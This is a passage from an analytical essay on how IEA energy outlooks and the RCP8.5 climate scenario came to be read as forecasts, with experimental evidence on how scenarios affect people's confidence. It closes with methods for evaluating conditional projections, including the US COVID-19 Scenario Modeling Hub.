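The outlook may still have affected investment. Lenders may have charged oil companies more because of it, and fields take years to develop, so a shortage could appear long after the decisions that caused it. Late in 2025 the IEA was expecting a short-term surplus of more than 3 million barrels a day, and the Hormuz crisis has since disrupted supply for reasons unrelated to exploration budgets. Supporters of the charge have not produced the more specific evidence it needs, such as board papers or lending rules that cite the IEA's peak, or a fall in spending at companies that relied on the outlook but not at others.

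The climate campaigners' charge from 2018 has the same weakness. Evidence that the backers of a coal mine cited the New Policies Scenario does not show that they would have cancelled the mine without it.

The best-documented decision that followed from reading scenarios as forecasts was the IEA's return to its Current Policies Scenario. American officials had attacked the peak as a bad forecast and threatened to leave the agency, which gets about 14% of its budget from the United States. When reporters asked Birol whether the administration had forced the change, he said that the agency received "suggestions, critiques and pushes from everywhere" (Thomet and Hours, 2025, *Renewables outpace fossil fuels despite US policy shift*).

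### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

Climate scientists have had a similar argument about RCP8.5, one of four Representative Concentration Pathways that research teams published in 2011 so that climate modellers could use the same inputs. The 8.5 is the extra energy, in watts per square metre, that greenhouse gases and other human influences would trap in 2100. To reach that level, the developers assumed a population of about 12 billion, slow growth in incomes, slow improvement in energy efficiency, no climate policy and heavy coal use.

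Keywan Riahi and colleagues, who built RCP8.5, contributed to the label by describing it in 2011 as a relatively conservative business-as-usual case. An overview of all four pathways, published alongside their paper, included a warning that they were not forecasts. The IPCC was also more careful than many of its readers. Its 2014 synthesis report put scenarios without additional climate policy between RCP6.0 and RCP8.5, so RCP8.5 was the top of that range.

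Modellers then made that range hard to see by running RCP4.5 and RCP8.5 first and giving RCP6.0 less attention. Researchers who wanted to show what climate policy could achieve often compared damage under RCP8.5 with damage under RCP4.5, and "business as usual" was a convenient name for RCP8.5. Other researchers copied the name, usually without asking how likely such heavy coal use was.

Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist, and Justin Ritchie, an energy researcher, counted thousands of papers that used RCP8.5, many of which presented it as business as usual. In 2021 they argued that climate science had treated an extreme scenario as the likely result of having no climate policy. Their counts show how common the phrase was, but they are weaker evidence of what each author believed, because a search for the phrase can also pick up papers that criticise its use. Zeke Hausfather and Glen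 Peters, two climate researchers, had made a similar case in *Nature* in 2020. They pointed out that RCP8.5 needed about a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100, more than some estimates of recoverable coal. They thought that warming of about 3°C was a more likely result of the policies then in force.

RCP8.5 also has defenders. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues reported in 2020 that total global carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of those in RCP8.5. They also found that it was the best match through mid-century under current and stated policies. Hausfather and Peters replied that the agreement depended on estimates of land-use emissions, and that fossil fuel emissions had fallen below the pathway. The comparison was also a weak test because the four pathways had not moved far apart by 2020.

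Other defences do not depend on RCP8.5 being likely. Its strong signal makes it easier for modellers to tell climate change from natural variation. A given amount of emissions could also cause more warming than expected if thawing permafrost releases more carbon than models assume. These are good reasons to run the scenario but not to call it business as usual.

Schwalm and colleagues took their estimates of future emissions partly from the IEA, treating its Current Policies Scenario as business as usual and its Stated Policies Scenario as business as intended. Hausfather and Peters relied on energy outlooks, including the IEA's, in which coal use stayed roughly flat. Researchers arguing over whether one scenario had been mistaken for a forecast thus settled the question with other scenarios whose developers said they were not forecasts. They had few alternatives, since hardly anyone publishes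 probabilities for emissions decades ahead. Pielke does much the same in *Watch Those Assumptions!* (2026). He explains that scenarios are not predictions, then compares the IEA's figures with two consultancies' forecasts of American electricity demand and concludes that they "cannot both be correct", although they could be if the IEA's conditions did not come about.

Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues, who also wrote the 2011 overview, dropped the old top level when they designed the scenarios for the newest round of climate modelling. They judged that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, had become implausible, citing the falling cost of renewable energy, the spread of climate policy and recent emissions. The new scenarios run from "High" to "Very Low". High has lower emissions than SSP5-8.5, and Medium roughly continues current policies.

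As with the IEA, it is hard to show that the label changed decisions. California's 2018 guidance on sea-level rise, which state and local planners use, gave only RCP8.5 figures for the years up to 2050. But sea level differs little between the pathways by then, so planners would have built much the same defences using another pathway. The label mattered more for estimates of damage late in the century, where the choice of pathway makes a large difference. The clearest consequence was again a political reaction to reading the scenario as a forecast. In May 2025 Trump issued an executive order on scientific standards that criticised federal agencies for using RCP8.5 and cited scientists' warnings against presenting it as likely.

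### Who is responsible for the misreading?

Developers use disclaimers to tell readers what they mean to claim. If a developer's other statements conflict with the disclaimer, readers who believe those statements are not careless.

The IEA gave readers good reason to treat its scenarios as forecasts. In 2020 it warned them against taking the Stated Policies Scenario (STEPS) as a baseline, but in 2024 Laura Cozzi, the director in charge of the outlook, said that "STEPS for us is the baseline". The IEA had dropped the Current Policies Scenario because it found it "difficult to imagine" such a path prevailing. This judgement about likelihood suggested to readers that the scenarios it kept were more likely. According to Axios, Birol's 2024 letter to the Republicans defended the agency's demand outlook as within the mainstream, which implies that the outlook is comparable with what others expect.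 In *Committed to a secure and sustainable energy future for all*, his 2019 reply to a letter about the outlook's influence, Birol described the agency's work as analysis of where the energy system and emissions "are headed".

A scenario's prominence also matters. Oil Change International estimated in *IEA New Policy Scenario Promotes Business as Usual* that about 80% of the outlook's focus was once on a single scenario. The 2025 edition was more balanced. Evans reports that it put the Current Policies Scenario first in the text and data tables but mentioned the Stated Policies Scenario slightly more often. Readers still found a central case, but they no longer agreed on which one. Equal treatment therefore seems to affect which scenario people take as the forecast more than whether they take one.

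Annual updates also make it more natural to read scenarios as forecasts. Each autumn the IEA publishes new figures, and journalists report the change from last year, as they would for a forecast. The figures often move because policies have changed, so the old ones may still be right for the old policies. The IEA also publishes actual forecasts. WAM's *World oil demand forecast to fall by 2.7 mb/d in 2026* (2026) covers one released six days before the 2026 outlook. RCP8.5's developers, by contrast, did not revise it each year, so researchers could keep calling it business as usual long after renewable energy had become cheap and growth in coal use had slowed.

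Headline findings can lose their conditions before they reach journalists. In 2021 Birol told *The Guardian* that "there will not be a need for new investments in oil and gas fields", as the Senate staff quote him. The underlying finding holds only if demand falls in line with the 1.5°C limit, as Evans (2025) explains in *IEA reiterates 'no new oil and gas needed'*. The agency's director therefore misled any reader who took his sentence as a prediction. The Hormuz figure is different, because another outlet reported it with its condition in the same week.

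Mills and Atkinson would hold the developer responsible for much more. They argue that scenarios should rest on realistic assumptions because people treat them as reasonable predictors. But if developers had to leave out every path that readers might mistake for a forecast, they could not publish a worst case or a net-zero path, which are useful because they differ from what people expect. The IEA takes the opposite view, according to Auke Hoekstra, a Dutch researcher and long-standing critic of its solar figures, who said in pv magazine USA that the agency's answer was that other people's use of the outlook as a forecast "is not their problem". That answer is inadequate from an agency that wants ministers to act on its numbers and knows they read them as forecasts.

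It is fairer to hold developers responsible for misreadings that they encouraged or could easily have prevented. The IEA could easily put the condition in the same sentence as the number, or stop calling a scenario the baseline after warning against that use. Readers, especially professional ones, are responsible for the rest. An investor who needs a forecast can buy one, and a think tank that prints the disclaimer cannot claim to have missed it. With RCP8.5, most of the responsibility lies with the researchers who repeated the label and the reviewers who accepted it, since the warning and the coal assumptions had both been in print since 2011.

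## Do scenarios narrow people's sense of what could happen?

A reader can accept that a scenario is not a forecast and still come away with a distorted view of the future. Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and David Keith, a specialist in energy and climate policy, argued in 2008 that this often happens. Analysts publish detailed storylines to open people's minds to uncertainty, but Morgan and Keith thought the storylines were more likely to make people overconfident, giving too small a range of outcomes and feeling too sure of it. If so, a disclaimer that the scenario is not a forecast doesn't help much, because readers can become overconfident without mistaking it for one.

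### Morgan and Keith's argument

Morgan and Keith started from the poor record of long-range energy projections, which they described as systematically overconfident. Schweizer's *2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report*, on research that Morgan supervised, cites an estimate that past forecasts of long-term American energy demand were nearly 75% too high on average. But the case against scenarios depends on how people respond to stories, since a bad record for forecasts is not evidence against scenarios.

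Suppose an outlook contains a scenario in which world oil demand falls by a fifth by 2040. Batteries get cheaper, Chinese cities ban petrol cars, Indian buyers follow, and refineries close. According to Morgan and Keith, most readers will find this story more probable than the statement alone that demand will fall by a fifth, because the detail gives them something to picture and a cause for each event.

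Having the battery story in mind then makes it harder to think of other ways demand could fall by a fifth, such as a long depression, a war that closed shipping lanes, or a cheap synthetic fuel, even if these are just as probable. Since people give little weight to futures they haven't imagined, the range they consider possible shrinks towards what the outlook described.

Publishing several scenarios does not obviously solve the problem, since developers rarely say how likely each one is. Morgan later pointed out, in the slides *Uncertainty in Global and Regional Emissions from the Energy System*, that one can attach probabilities to regions of the future but not to lines. A scenario that gives one figure for each year is a line. The chance that the world will follow it exactly is practically zero, so stating that probability would be of little use. Nobody can say how likely the scenario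 is without first deciding how far the world may stray from it and still count as following it.

### The conjunction fallacy and support theory

The first part of the argument relies on the *conjunction fallacy*, the mistake of judging a combination of events more probable than one of the events alone. Psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it in 1982 with professional forecasters at a conference in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group's typical estimate was more than three times as high, although the two events together cannot be more probable than the suspension alone. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to believe.

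The more detailed a scenario is, the less likely it is that all of it will happen. In the earlier example of a modal scenario, ten steps at 80% each gave the whole story a chance of about 11%. The chance that the story is still on course is already down to 51% after three steps and 33% after five.

If a story has ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before it, the whole story has about an 11% chance of happening. A reader who finds every step believable may feel about 80% sure of the whole story, which is more than seven times too high. For the story to be as likely as not, each step would need a probability of about 93%.

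The story's ending can be much more likely than the story. Suppose twenty other routes lead to the same ending, each with a 2% chance, and no two routes can happen together. The ending then has a chance of 11% + 40%, or about 51%. A reader who works out the 11% correctly but can't think of any other routes will badly underrate the ending. Morgan and Keith's argument covers both overrating the story and overlooking the alternatives.

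The futurist Cascio (2011) observes in *The Foresight Paradox* that the more certain and detailed a forecast is, the more readily people accept it and the less likely it is to come true.

The second part of the argument relies on *availability*, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In 1973 Tversky and Kahneman wrote that people use "the plausibility of the scenarios that come to mind" as a clue to how likely an event is. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) quotes the passage as evidence that people do not distinguish plausibility from probability.

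Tversky and Derek Koehler brought these findings together in 1994 in *support theory*, which holds that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description A brings to mind a certain amount of supporting evidence, s(A). The judged probability of A rather than B is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

A reader who gives equal support, 3 and 3, to "oil demand peaks by 2030" and "it does not" puts the chance of a peak at 50%. If an outlook then describes the peak in detail and her support for it doubles to 6, her probability rises to 67% (6 out of 9), although she may have learned nothing that makes a peak more likely. Craig Fox and Richard Birke found a similar effect in lawyers, who gave higher probabilities to possible trial outcomes when the researchers described them in more detail.

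The theory implies that describing some futures makes them seem more likely and makes the others seem less likely. A single story should therefore narrow a reader's view, but a varied set might widen it, perhaps too far.

### Imagining an event makes it seem likelier

Some of the clearest experimental evidence concerns single scenarios. Larry Gregory and Anne Duran reviewed it in 2001 and concluded that people who read or imagine a scenario about an event become more likely to believe it will happen. In one study, before the 1976 American presidential election, people who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning thought his victory more likely than people who had imagined Gerald Ford winning. In another, Gregory and two colleagues visited homeowners in Arizona before cable television arrived there. They told some homeowners about its benefits and asked others to imagine themselves enjoying it. About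 47% of those who had imagined it later subscribed, compared with about 20% of those who had been told about the benefits.

Gregory and Duran saw this partly as an opportunity, since forecasters can present a forecast as a story to help people accept it. The result is less welcome to a developer who doesn't want readers to believe that the story will happen. But the cable study measured what people chose to do, and homeowners can make a prediction about their own subscriptions come true, while readers don't control world oil demand in the same way.

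### Experiments on confidence

Developers usually publish several scenarios, partly so that no single story will dominate. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, tested whether this works. In their study, 186 students read one scenario, two scenarios or none, then forecast quantities such as Chicago's murder rate and the world's population over the next fifty years. Those who read any scenario were more confident in their forecasts than those who read none. Those who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one.

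Kuhn and Sniezek measured participants' uncertainty separately from their confidence, using the ranges in which they expected the outcomes to fall. Confidence rose whatever participants read, but uncertainty depended on the number and type of scenarios. So people can feel surer of a forecast without giving a narrower range for it. Morgan and Keith's claim is mainly about the range, so the rise in confidence supports it less than it first appears to.

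Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) ran a more controlled experiment in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*. They gave 68 business students charts of the past twenty weeks' demand for six phones and tablets and asked them to forecast the next week. One group saw only the charts. The other two groups also read a short optimistic scenario and a short pessimistic one for each product, in either mild or strong language. The researchers had generated the demand figures as random variation around 125 units, so the best possible forecast was 125.

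| Group | Average error of forecast (units) |
|---|---|
| Charts only | 16.9 |
| Charts and mild scenarios | 24.3 |
| Charts and strong scenarios | 23.4 |

The scenarios increased the average error by about 40%, while commercial forecasting software had an error of 10.7. Participants in every group tended to read too much into the latest week's demand, and the scenarios made this worse. When that week's demand was high, participants seemed to rely on the optimistic scenario and discount the pessimistic one. In the exit questionnaire, they rated the scenarios' usefulness for making their forecasts at more than 4 out of 5.

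Students in all three groups were about equally overconfident, whether or not they saw scenarios. Their confidence ratings implied that demand typically varied by about 5 units, when the true standard deviation was 12.5 for half the products and 25 for the others. This counts against the planners' hope that a best case and a worst case would make people allow for more variation, but it does not confirm Morgan and Keith's claim either. The students who saw no scenarios already underestimated the variation so badly that there was little room for scenarios to make things worse.

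The design also put scenarios at a disadvantage. The stories had no effect on the demand figures, so any student who took them seriously did worse. A real scenario can contain information, such as the effect of a subsidy on electric car sales, and a reader who ignored it would also make mistakes.

Two other experiments come closer to supporting Morgan and Keith. In *Scenarios as channels of forecast advice* (2013), Önkal, Sayım and Gönül gave participants past data and a model's forecast, with a best-case scenario, a worst-case scenario, both or neither. According to Goodwin and colleagues, the scenarios raised participants' confidence when participants gave their forecasts as ranges. In 1987, Steven Schnaars and Martin Topol gave people optimistic, pessimistic and middle scenarios and found that they became more confident in their sales forecasts but no more accurate.

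### Evidence that scenarios widen the range

Other results suggest the opposite. In a 1993 study, the management scholar Paul Schoemaker asked MBA students to forecast ranges for quantities such as profit margins and market shares in strategic problems they had chosen. Their ranges were wider after they worked with scenarios. Schoemaker agreed that a detailed story can make an unlikely future feel likely, but he thought this was part of what makes scenarios useful. A manager who gives too little thought to a price collapse may be better off with a vivid story that makes a collapse seem somewhat too likely.

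The study had no control group, so some of the widening might have come from the students thinking about the same questions twice. But the students also knew their subjects well, whereas Kuhn and Sniezek's participants had little reason to have thought about Chicago's murder rate. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) suggest in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* that either difference could explain why the two studies disagree.

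*Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* (2019), by Goodwin and four colleagues, describes two experiments in which people made forecasts assuming that a best-case or worst-case scenario came true. Some saw only that scenario, and others also saw its opposite. Those who saw both made more extreme forecasts, higher for the best case and lower for the worst. A planner will therefore get a wider range by asking one person for both forecasts than by showing the two scenarios to different people.

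The people who saw both scenarios forecast a wider gap between the two futures and were also more confident in each forecast. Each person was estimating a conditional probability, P(y | x), the chance of an outcome given one scenario's assumptions, so the other scenario's assumptions should not have affected the answer. The range widened through an error of judgement, so a wider range is not always better.

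*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017), by Howard Kunreuther, David Krantz and others, directly compared scenarios with forecasts. Participants recommended a strategy for managing a fishery under great uncertainty, using a decision tool that presented the future either as scenarios or as forecasts. Those who used scenarios more often chose strategies that worked reasonably well across the whole range of conditions, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst cases. The IPCC's scenario team had hoped for this benefit when it declined to name a best guess.

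Philip Tetlock found that scenarios can widen people's sense of what could happen too far. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), his study of how well specialists predict events, he asked experts on Canada and Japan for the probabilities of several possible futures, including the secession of Quebec. The experts then worked through detailed scenarios and gave their probabilities again. They raised the probabilities of the futures they had just imagined so much that the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%.

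Tetlock divided his experts into hedgehogs, who interpret events through one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many. Foxes were generally the better forecasters, but the scenario exercises harmed their forecasts more than the hedgehogs', because foxes found it easier to believe several stories at once. The exercises led them to take Quebec's secession more seriously, which made their forecasts worse because Quebec stayed in Canada. They could have caught the error by checking that the probabilities of mutually exclusive futures covering every possibility added up to 100%. Scenario developers who refuse to discuss probabilities cannot ask readers to make that check.

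Support theory can account for both Tetlock's results and Morgan and Keith's concern. Tetlock's experts worked through several quite different futures, and each future gained support as they thought about it. Morgan and Keith were worried about the futures that nobody had described. The effect of a scenario set should therefore depend heavily on which scenarios the developers include and how different they are.

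### Experts with real decisions

Most of these participants were students, and many had only a few minutes to read a few paragraphs. Phadnis and colleagues studied experts in three day-long workshops at American transport agencies. The experts included government planners and chief executives of transport firms, and the agencies planned to use their advice on investment over the next thirty years. Each expert judged a list of projects before the workshop, after working through one scenario, and after hearing how the projects had fared in all the scenarios.

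Using several scenarios did not consistently change the experts' confidence. At an ocean port, average confidence was 81.1% before the workshop and 81.4% afterwards, although the experts changed 198 of their 285 judgements. Some became more confident and others less, and the changes almost cancelled out.

The single scenarios did influence the experts' opinions. When an expert's judgement of a project changed, it became more favourable 63% of the time if the group had found the project useful in the scenario, compared with 47% for all changed judgements. If the group had found the project wasteful, the judgement became less favourable 69% of the time, compared with 53% overall. Part of this link may come from the method, because the researchers identified useful projects from the experts' own votes. An expert who came to like a project during the day could have voted for it and then rated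 it more highly, regardless of the scenario.

In the third workshop, 27 experts at a federal agency favored more flexible investments after using the scenarios. The share of their recommendations that committed to specific projects, the least flexible way of investing, fell from 65% to 50%, while the share for a more flexible option rose from 12% to 23%. People who become less certain about the future have good reason to keep more options open, so the scenarios may have widened the experts' views even if this didn't show up in their confidence.

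The workshops had no control group, because the agencies needed advice from everyone. A day of discussion with colleagues might have had the same effect without any scenarios. The researchers' statistical test also treated the 351 pairs of recommendations as independent, although each expert supplied thirteen of them, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

### Stories and ranges

Critics of the IEA often say that readers anchor on its range. *Anchoring* is the tendency to keep an estimate close to a number seen beforehand. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known demonstration, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then guessed what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The typical guess was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65, although the wheel obviously had nothing to do with the question.

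A number from a respected energy agency probably has at least as much influence as a number spun on a wheel. But the experiments on scenarios provide little evidence about this, because they mainly used stories. Goodwin and colleagues, for instance, used pairs of scenarios that described good reviews and trouble with a supplier but gave no sales figures. None of the experiments was designed to test whether people who have seen a published range, such as 28–35% for electricity's share of energy use, become less willing to consider 40%.

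Derbyshire and colleagues come closest to studying ranges, though their participants produced the ranges themselves. They asked people for extreme high and low values for outcomes such as deaths from further waves of coronavirus in the United Kingdom. One group was asked for values that were extreme "yet still probable", another for values that were extreme yet still plausible, and a third for surprising values. The first two groups gave similar values, and only the third gave more extreme ones. The number and complexity of the causes participants considered made no difference. This is some evidence against the idea that added detail narrows people's views, though the causes appeared in diagrams, not stories.

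This finding creates a problem for developers who, like the IPCC, ask that scenarios be plausible. Many planners prefer "plausible" to "probable" because they think it allows for stranger futures. If the people who choose the highest and lowest scenarios interpret the two words much the same way, the range may already be too narrow when the developers publish it.

Schweizer's research also suggests that developers can narrow the range of outcomes before readers see it. She worked out how high and how low American electricity demand could plausibly go by 2050. Her high case included electric heating, widespread desalination and enough plug-in hybrid cars to add about 40% to demand by themselves. In her low case, efficiency measures avoided about 40% of expected demand. Her range was much wider than that of the official outlooks of 2008 and 2009. Those outlooks ended in 2030, which explains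 some of the difference because uncertainty grows with time, but they also left out any large change in technology.

### From the laboratory to the ministry

A ministry reading an energy outlook differs from these experiments in ways that could make scenarios more or less influential. Its analysts know the subject and can compare other forecasts, as American officials did when they chose between the IEA and their own Energy Information Administration. Several people will usually discuss the numbers before a minister acts on them. Phadnis and colleagues also found that the experts who were most certain of a judgement beforehand were the least likely to change it after using one scenario. At the port, experts changed 37% of the judgements they were most certain of, compared with 71% of all judgements. A minister with firm views on oil may therefore be hard to influence with any scenario.

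On the other hand, an outlook has more authority than a paragraph written for an experiment. It also appears every year, so officials may see the same central scenario many times. Phadnis and colleagues studied a single use of scenarios and warned that repeated use, as at Shell, might have a different effect.

Officials also read an outlook differently from the workshop participants. The transport experts spent a whole day on the scenarios and had to discuss every one before giving their final judgements. An official reading a summary and a headline figure may look at only one scenario, as many readers of the IEA's 2025 edition did. In that case, the results on single stories are a better guide to how the outlook affects that official than the results on sets, even though the agency published a set.

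A more direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give each energy official one of three versions of the IEA's 2026 outlook. The first would include all three main scenarios, in which electricity's share in 2035 ranges from 28% to 35%. The second would leave out the net-zero scenario, which narrows the range to 28–29%. The third would contain only facts about the present. The researchers could then ask each official for a range that has a 90% chance of containing the actual share. If the officials who saw the 28–29% range gave narrower answers than those who saw no scenarios, Morgan and Keith would have the evidence they need.

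## Can a projection be wrong if its assumptions never came true?

When actual outcomes differ from an IEA scenario, the agency can answer that governments did something the scenario had not assumed. That may explain all of the difference, some of it or almost none. A conditional projection is a claim about what would happen if its assumptions held, so it can be wrong even if they never came true. Checking whether it was wrong requires estimating an outcome that nobody observed.

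### Two sources of error

Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, divide a projection's error into two parts. *Scenario deviation* is the error that arises because the assumed conditions did not come about. *Model miscalibration* is the error that would remain even if they had.

Let M(a) be the model's figure under the assumed conditions *a*. T(a) is the figure that those conditions would really have produced, and T(r) is the figure that occurred under the real conditions *r*. Then

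M(a) − T(r) = [M(a) − T(a)] + [T(a) − T(r)]

observed deviation = model miscalibration + scenario deviation

The equation always holds, because T(a) cancels out. But T(a) is also the one term that nobody can look up.

In an invented example, an agency projects that the world will install 120 gigawatts (GW) of solar panels in 2030 if governments keep their present subsidies. Governments raise the subsidies, and the world installs 200 GW. Economists later estimate that it would have installed 180 GW under the old subsidies. The miss then divides as

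−80 = −60 − 20

The agency can truthfully say that policy changed, but the change explains only 20 of the 80 GW missing from its projection. The projection would have left out the other 60 GW even if no government had changed its subsidies.

Now suppose that the agency had projected 190 GW, the world installed 195 GW, and economists put the figure under the old subsidies at 150 GW:

−5 = +40 − 45

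The projection looks excellent only because the new subsidies added 45 GW, which offset the agency's 40 GW overestimate of what the old subsidies would achieve. A minister who read the projection before the change might have decided that she did not need new subsidies, because she expected the old ones to deliver 190 GW when they would have delivered 150 GW.

| | Projected 120 GW | Projected 190 GW |
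|---|---|---|
| Installed | 200 | 195 |
| Estimate had the assumptions held | 180 | 150 |
| Observed deviation | −80 | −5 |
| Model miscalibration | −60 | +40 |
| Scenario deviation | −20 | −45 |
| Total error | 80 | 85 |

The last row is Howerton and Lessler's "total error", which adds the sizes of the two parts, ignoring their signs. By that measure, the near-hit is slightly worse than the obvious miss. Total error is a useful warning against trusting near-hits, but it is a poor way to judge the agency, because it includes the effect of the change in subsidies, which the agency never claimed to foresee. Howerton and Lessler argue that miscalibration matters most, because people base decisions on what a model projects for the scenarios as specified.

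Rerunning a model with the conditions that really occurred helps to check it, but doesn't show whether its projections were right for the conditions they assumed. Suppose an epidemic model underestimates how much vaccination reduces infections. It could be exactly right for a state where 40% of people were vaccinated, and still project too few infections at 30% and too many at 50%. If the published scenarios assumed 30% and 50%, both projections were wrong, and a rerun at 40% would not reveal it.

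Using the formula also requires deciding what belongs in *a*. For example, all the scenarios in an epidemic study might use the same figure for vaccine effectiveness. If that figure turns out to be wrong, an evaluator can treat it as a failed assumption and classify the error as scenario deviation, or treat it as part of the model and classify the error as miscalibration. Howerton and Lessler accept either choice but want developers to make it when they design the scenarios. Otherwise, a developer could wait for the outcome and then attribute the model's errors to failed assumptions.

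### Estimating what nobody observed

Howerton and Lessler describe three ways to estimate miscalibration. Their running example is a set of models that project an epidemic's infections or hospitalizations in many places under two scenarios, low and high vaccination coverage. Actual coverage then differs from place to place and usually matches neither scenario.

The simplest method is to grade only the scenarios whose assumptions came close to what happened. If the scenarios assumed 30% and 50% and a state reached 33%, the evaluator compares only the 30% projection with the state's actual infections. This needs no extra modelling, but somebody has to decide how close the assumptions must be. If the rule is too loose, errors that came from the assumptions count against the model, and if it is too strict, there may be no scenarios left to grade. The evaluator also learns little about the excluded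 scenarios, which may be the ones that a decision depended on.

A second method is to fit a curve to the errors. Each team reruns its model for every state with the coverage that the state really had, and the evaluator compares the result with the state's actual infections. That gives one error per state, at many levels of coverage, and the evaluator uses the curve to estimate the error at 30% and at 50%. The method assumes that a state's coverage is unrelated to the model's error there, and it needs many places with different conditions. It also depends on the teams' honesty, because they know by then what happened and have a reason to let that knowledge improve the rerun. Howerton and Lessler suggest building a simple stand-in for each model beforehand, so that nobody has to rerun the original.

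The evaluator can instead use data from all the states to estimate how infections vary with vaccine coverage. She then estimates how many infections each state would have had at 30% and at 50% coverage and compares those estimates with the original projections, without any team having to rerun its model. But states with high coverage may differ in other ways, such as having fewer crowded cities, and if she is careless she will attribute the resulting difference in infections to the vaccine. She therefore needs data on whatever else affects infections, and any error in her estimates will affect every team's score.

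Howerton and Lessler tested the methods on a simulated epidemic in 50 places, so they knew the right answers. They wrote a "true" model of the epidemic and a group of imperfect ones that misjudged how fast the disease spread. The imperfect models made projections for 30% and 50% coverage, while actual coverage fell anywhere between the two.

Grading only the closest scenario gave biased results for both levels of coverage. In some places the two sources of error cancelled, so a poor projection seemed to have almost no error. Elsewhere an almost perfect projection looked bad because coverage had differed from the assumption. Fitting the errors or the outcomes worked better. Howerton and Lessler compared the estimated spread of errors with the true spread for 20 combinations of model and scenario. The difference was not statistically significant in 14 combinations when they fitted the errors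 and in 10 when they fitted the outcomes.

They nonetheless prefer fitting the outcomes in most cases. The simulation favoured fitting the errors by assuming that every team reran its model honestly and exactly, which real teams may not do. Fitting the errors has an advantage where the outcome bends sharply, as infections do near herd immunity, because the epidemic models may capture the bend better than a statistical curve. Evaluators should use both methods where they can.

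The test was easy. The imperfect models had the same basic structure as the true epidemic, so none left out an important cause. The evaluators had perfect data, including how fast the disease really spread in each place, which nobody would know in practice. Ten or fourteen successes out of twenty is modest under those conditions. The closest-scenario method did badly even in this test, which is a strong reason to distrust it in harder cases.

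### The COVID-19 hub

Few scenario exercises have checked their record as thoroughly as the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub. From December 2020 it asked teams of modellers to project cases, hospital admissions and deaths over the following three to twelve months. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, assessed the rounds that the hub ran between February 2021 and November 2022. The hub published fourteen of the sixteen. One of the other two was for practice, and the Omicron variant made the other out of date before its release.

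Most rounds had four scenarios, which combined two uncertain conditions, or axes, at two levels each. One axis might be vaccination coverage of 70% or 80%, and the other a new variant that spread quickly or less quickly. The designers wanted the true value of each condition to fall between the two levels. Howerton and colleagues could check nineteen axes against later data, and in fourteen of them the true value fell between the levels for at least most of the period.

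The five failures all concerned vaccination coverage. In the seventh round both levels were too low, and in the sixteenth both were too high. The designers did better on the biology of known variants, where every axis that the evaluators could check contained most or all of the later estimates. The evaluators lacked good data on compliance, so they could not check assumptions about distancing and similar measures. They also could not check assumptions about how well hypothetical variants would evade immunity. The record of fourteen successes out of nineteen therefore leaves out some of the conditions that were hardest to predict.

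In seven of the fourteen public rounds, a variant that the scenarios had not anticipated became dominant before the projections ended, after an average of 22 weeks (median 16). The hub also took about five weeks to publish projections once the scenarios were finished, so part of each scenario's useful life had passed before anyone could read the results.

The evaluators wanted to grade the models separately from the assumptions, so they discarded the 79 of 400 weeks that came after an unforeseen variant had passed 50% of infections. For the remaining weeks they kept the scenario closest to reality, or two when they could not choose between them. They then looked at the 95% intervals, the ranges that should contain the outcome 95% of the time if the scenario's assumptions hold.

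The hub's combined projection averaged the teams' probabilities after trimming the extremes. Its 95% intervals contained the actual number of cases 79% of the time, hospital admissions 80% of the time, and deaths 78% of the time. The evaluation calls this "near target levels", which is generous, since cases fell outside the interval 21% of the time, about four times the intended 5%. Single models' intervals typically contained the outcome only about 40% of the time, so combining the models removed a good deal of overconfidence but not all of it.

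Some of that shortfall may have arisen because even the closest scenario differed from reality. The evaluators also judged closeness by national vaccination figures, although states differed. Howerton and Lessler, who both worked on the hub, later advised against the closest-scenario method except where nothing else is possible. The intervals are still good evidence of overconfidence, because the gap is large and the evaluators had already removed the worst mismatches, but 79% is not a pure measure of miscalibration.

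The evaluation also checked for projections that were right for the wrong reasons. If the models were sound, the scenarios closest to reality should have produced the most accurate projections, and they did in 24 of 42 comparisons (57%). In the rest, a scenario with less realistic assumptions did as well or better, or the extra weeks after a new variant improved the score. This could happen if errors cancelled, as in the 190 GW example, or if the scenarios barely differed from one another.

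A projection can miss even when its stated assumptions hold. In the sixth round, the designers' ranges contained both the Delta variant's transmissibility and the vaccination coverage that followed. The models still missed the timing and size of the Delta wave, and the hub performed worse in this period than in any other. The evaluators blame several things, including vaccine protection that faded unexpectedly fast and changes in people's behaviour. The hub had not presented these as conditions, and a health official reading the sixth round had no reason to think the projection depended on them. A defender could still call them failed assumptions, since no scenario had specified them correctly.

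When Omicron arrived, the designers' ranges again included the variant's main properties, partly because early data was available from South Africa. This time the models' projections also matched the wave closely over three months. High immune escape and fairly stable behaviour left fewer sources of error.

The hub's error score was 46% lower for cases and 58% lower for deaths than that of a naive model in which the epidemic stayed at its current level. As expected, it did worse than four-week-ahead forecasts, which for most weeks used much more recent data. Its most serious weakness was that when numbers rose, it correctly projected the rise only 24% of the time. Even in this careful evaluation, most of the answers depend on a judgement about which scenarios came close enough to what happened.

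### Correcting old climate projections

Climate researchers have an advantage over epidemiologists because physics gives them a fairly stable link between the condition they assume and the outcome they project. A climate model assumes a path for greenhouse gases and other influences, then calculates the warming. That path is often wrong for reasons unrelated to climate physics, such as a recession or a treaty.

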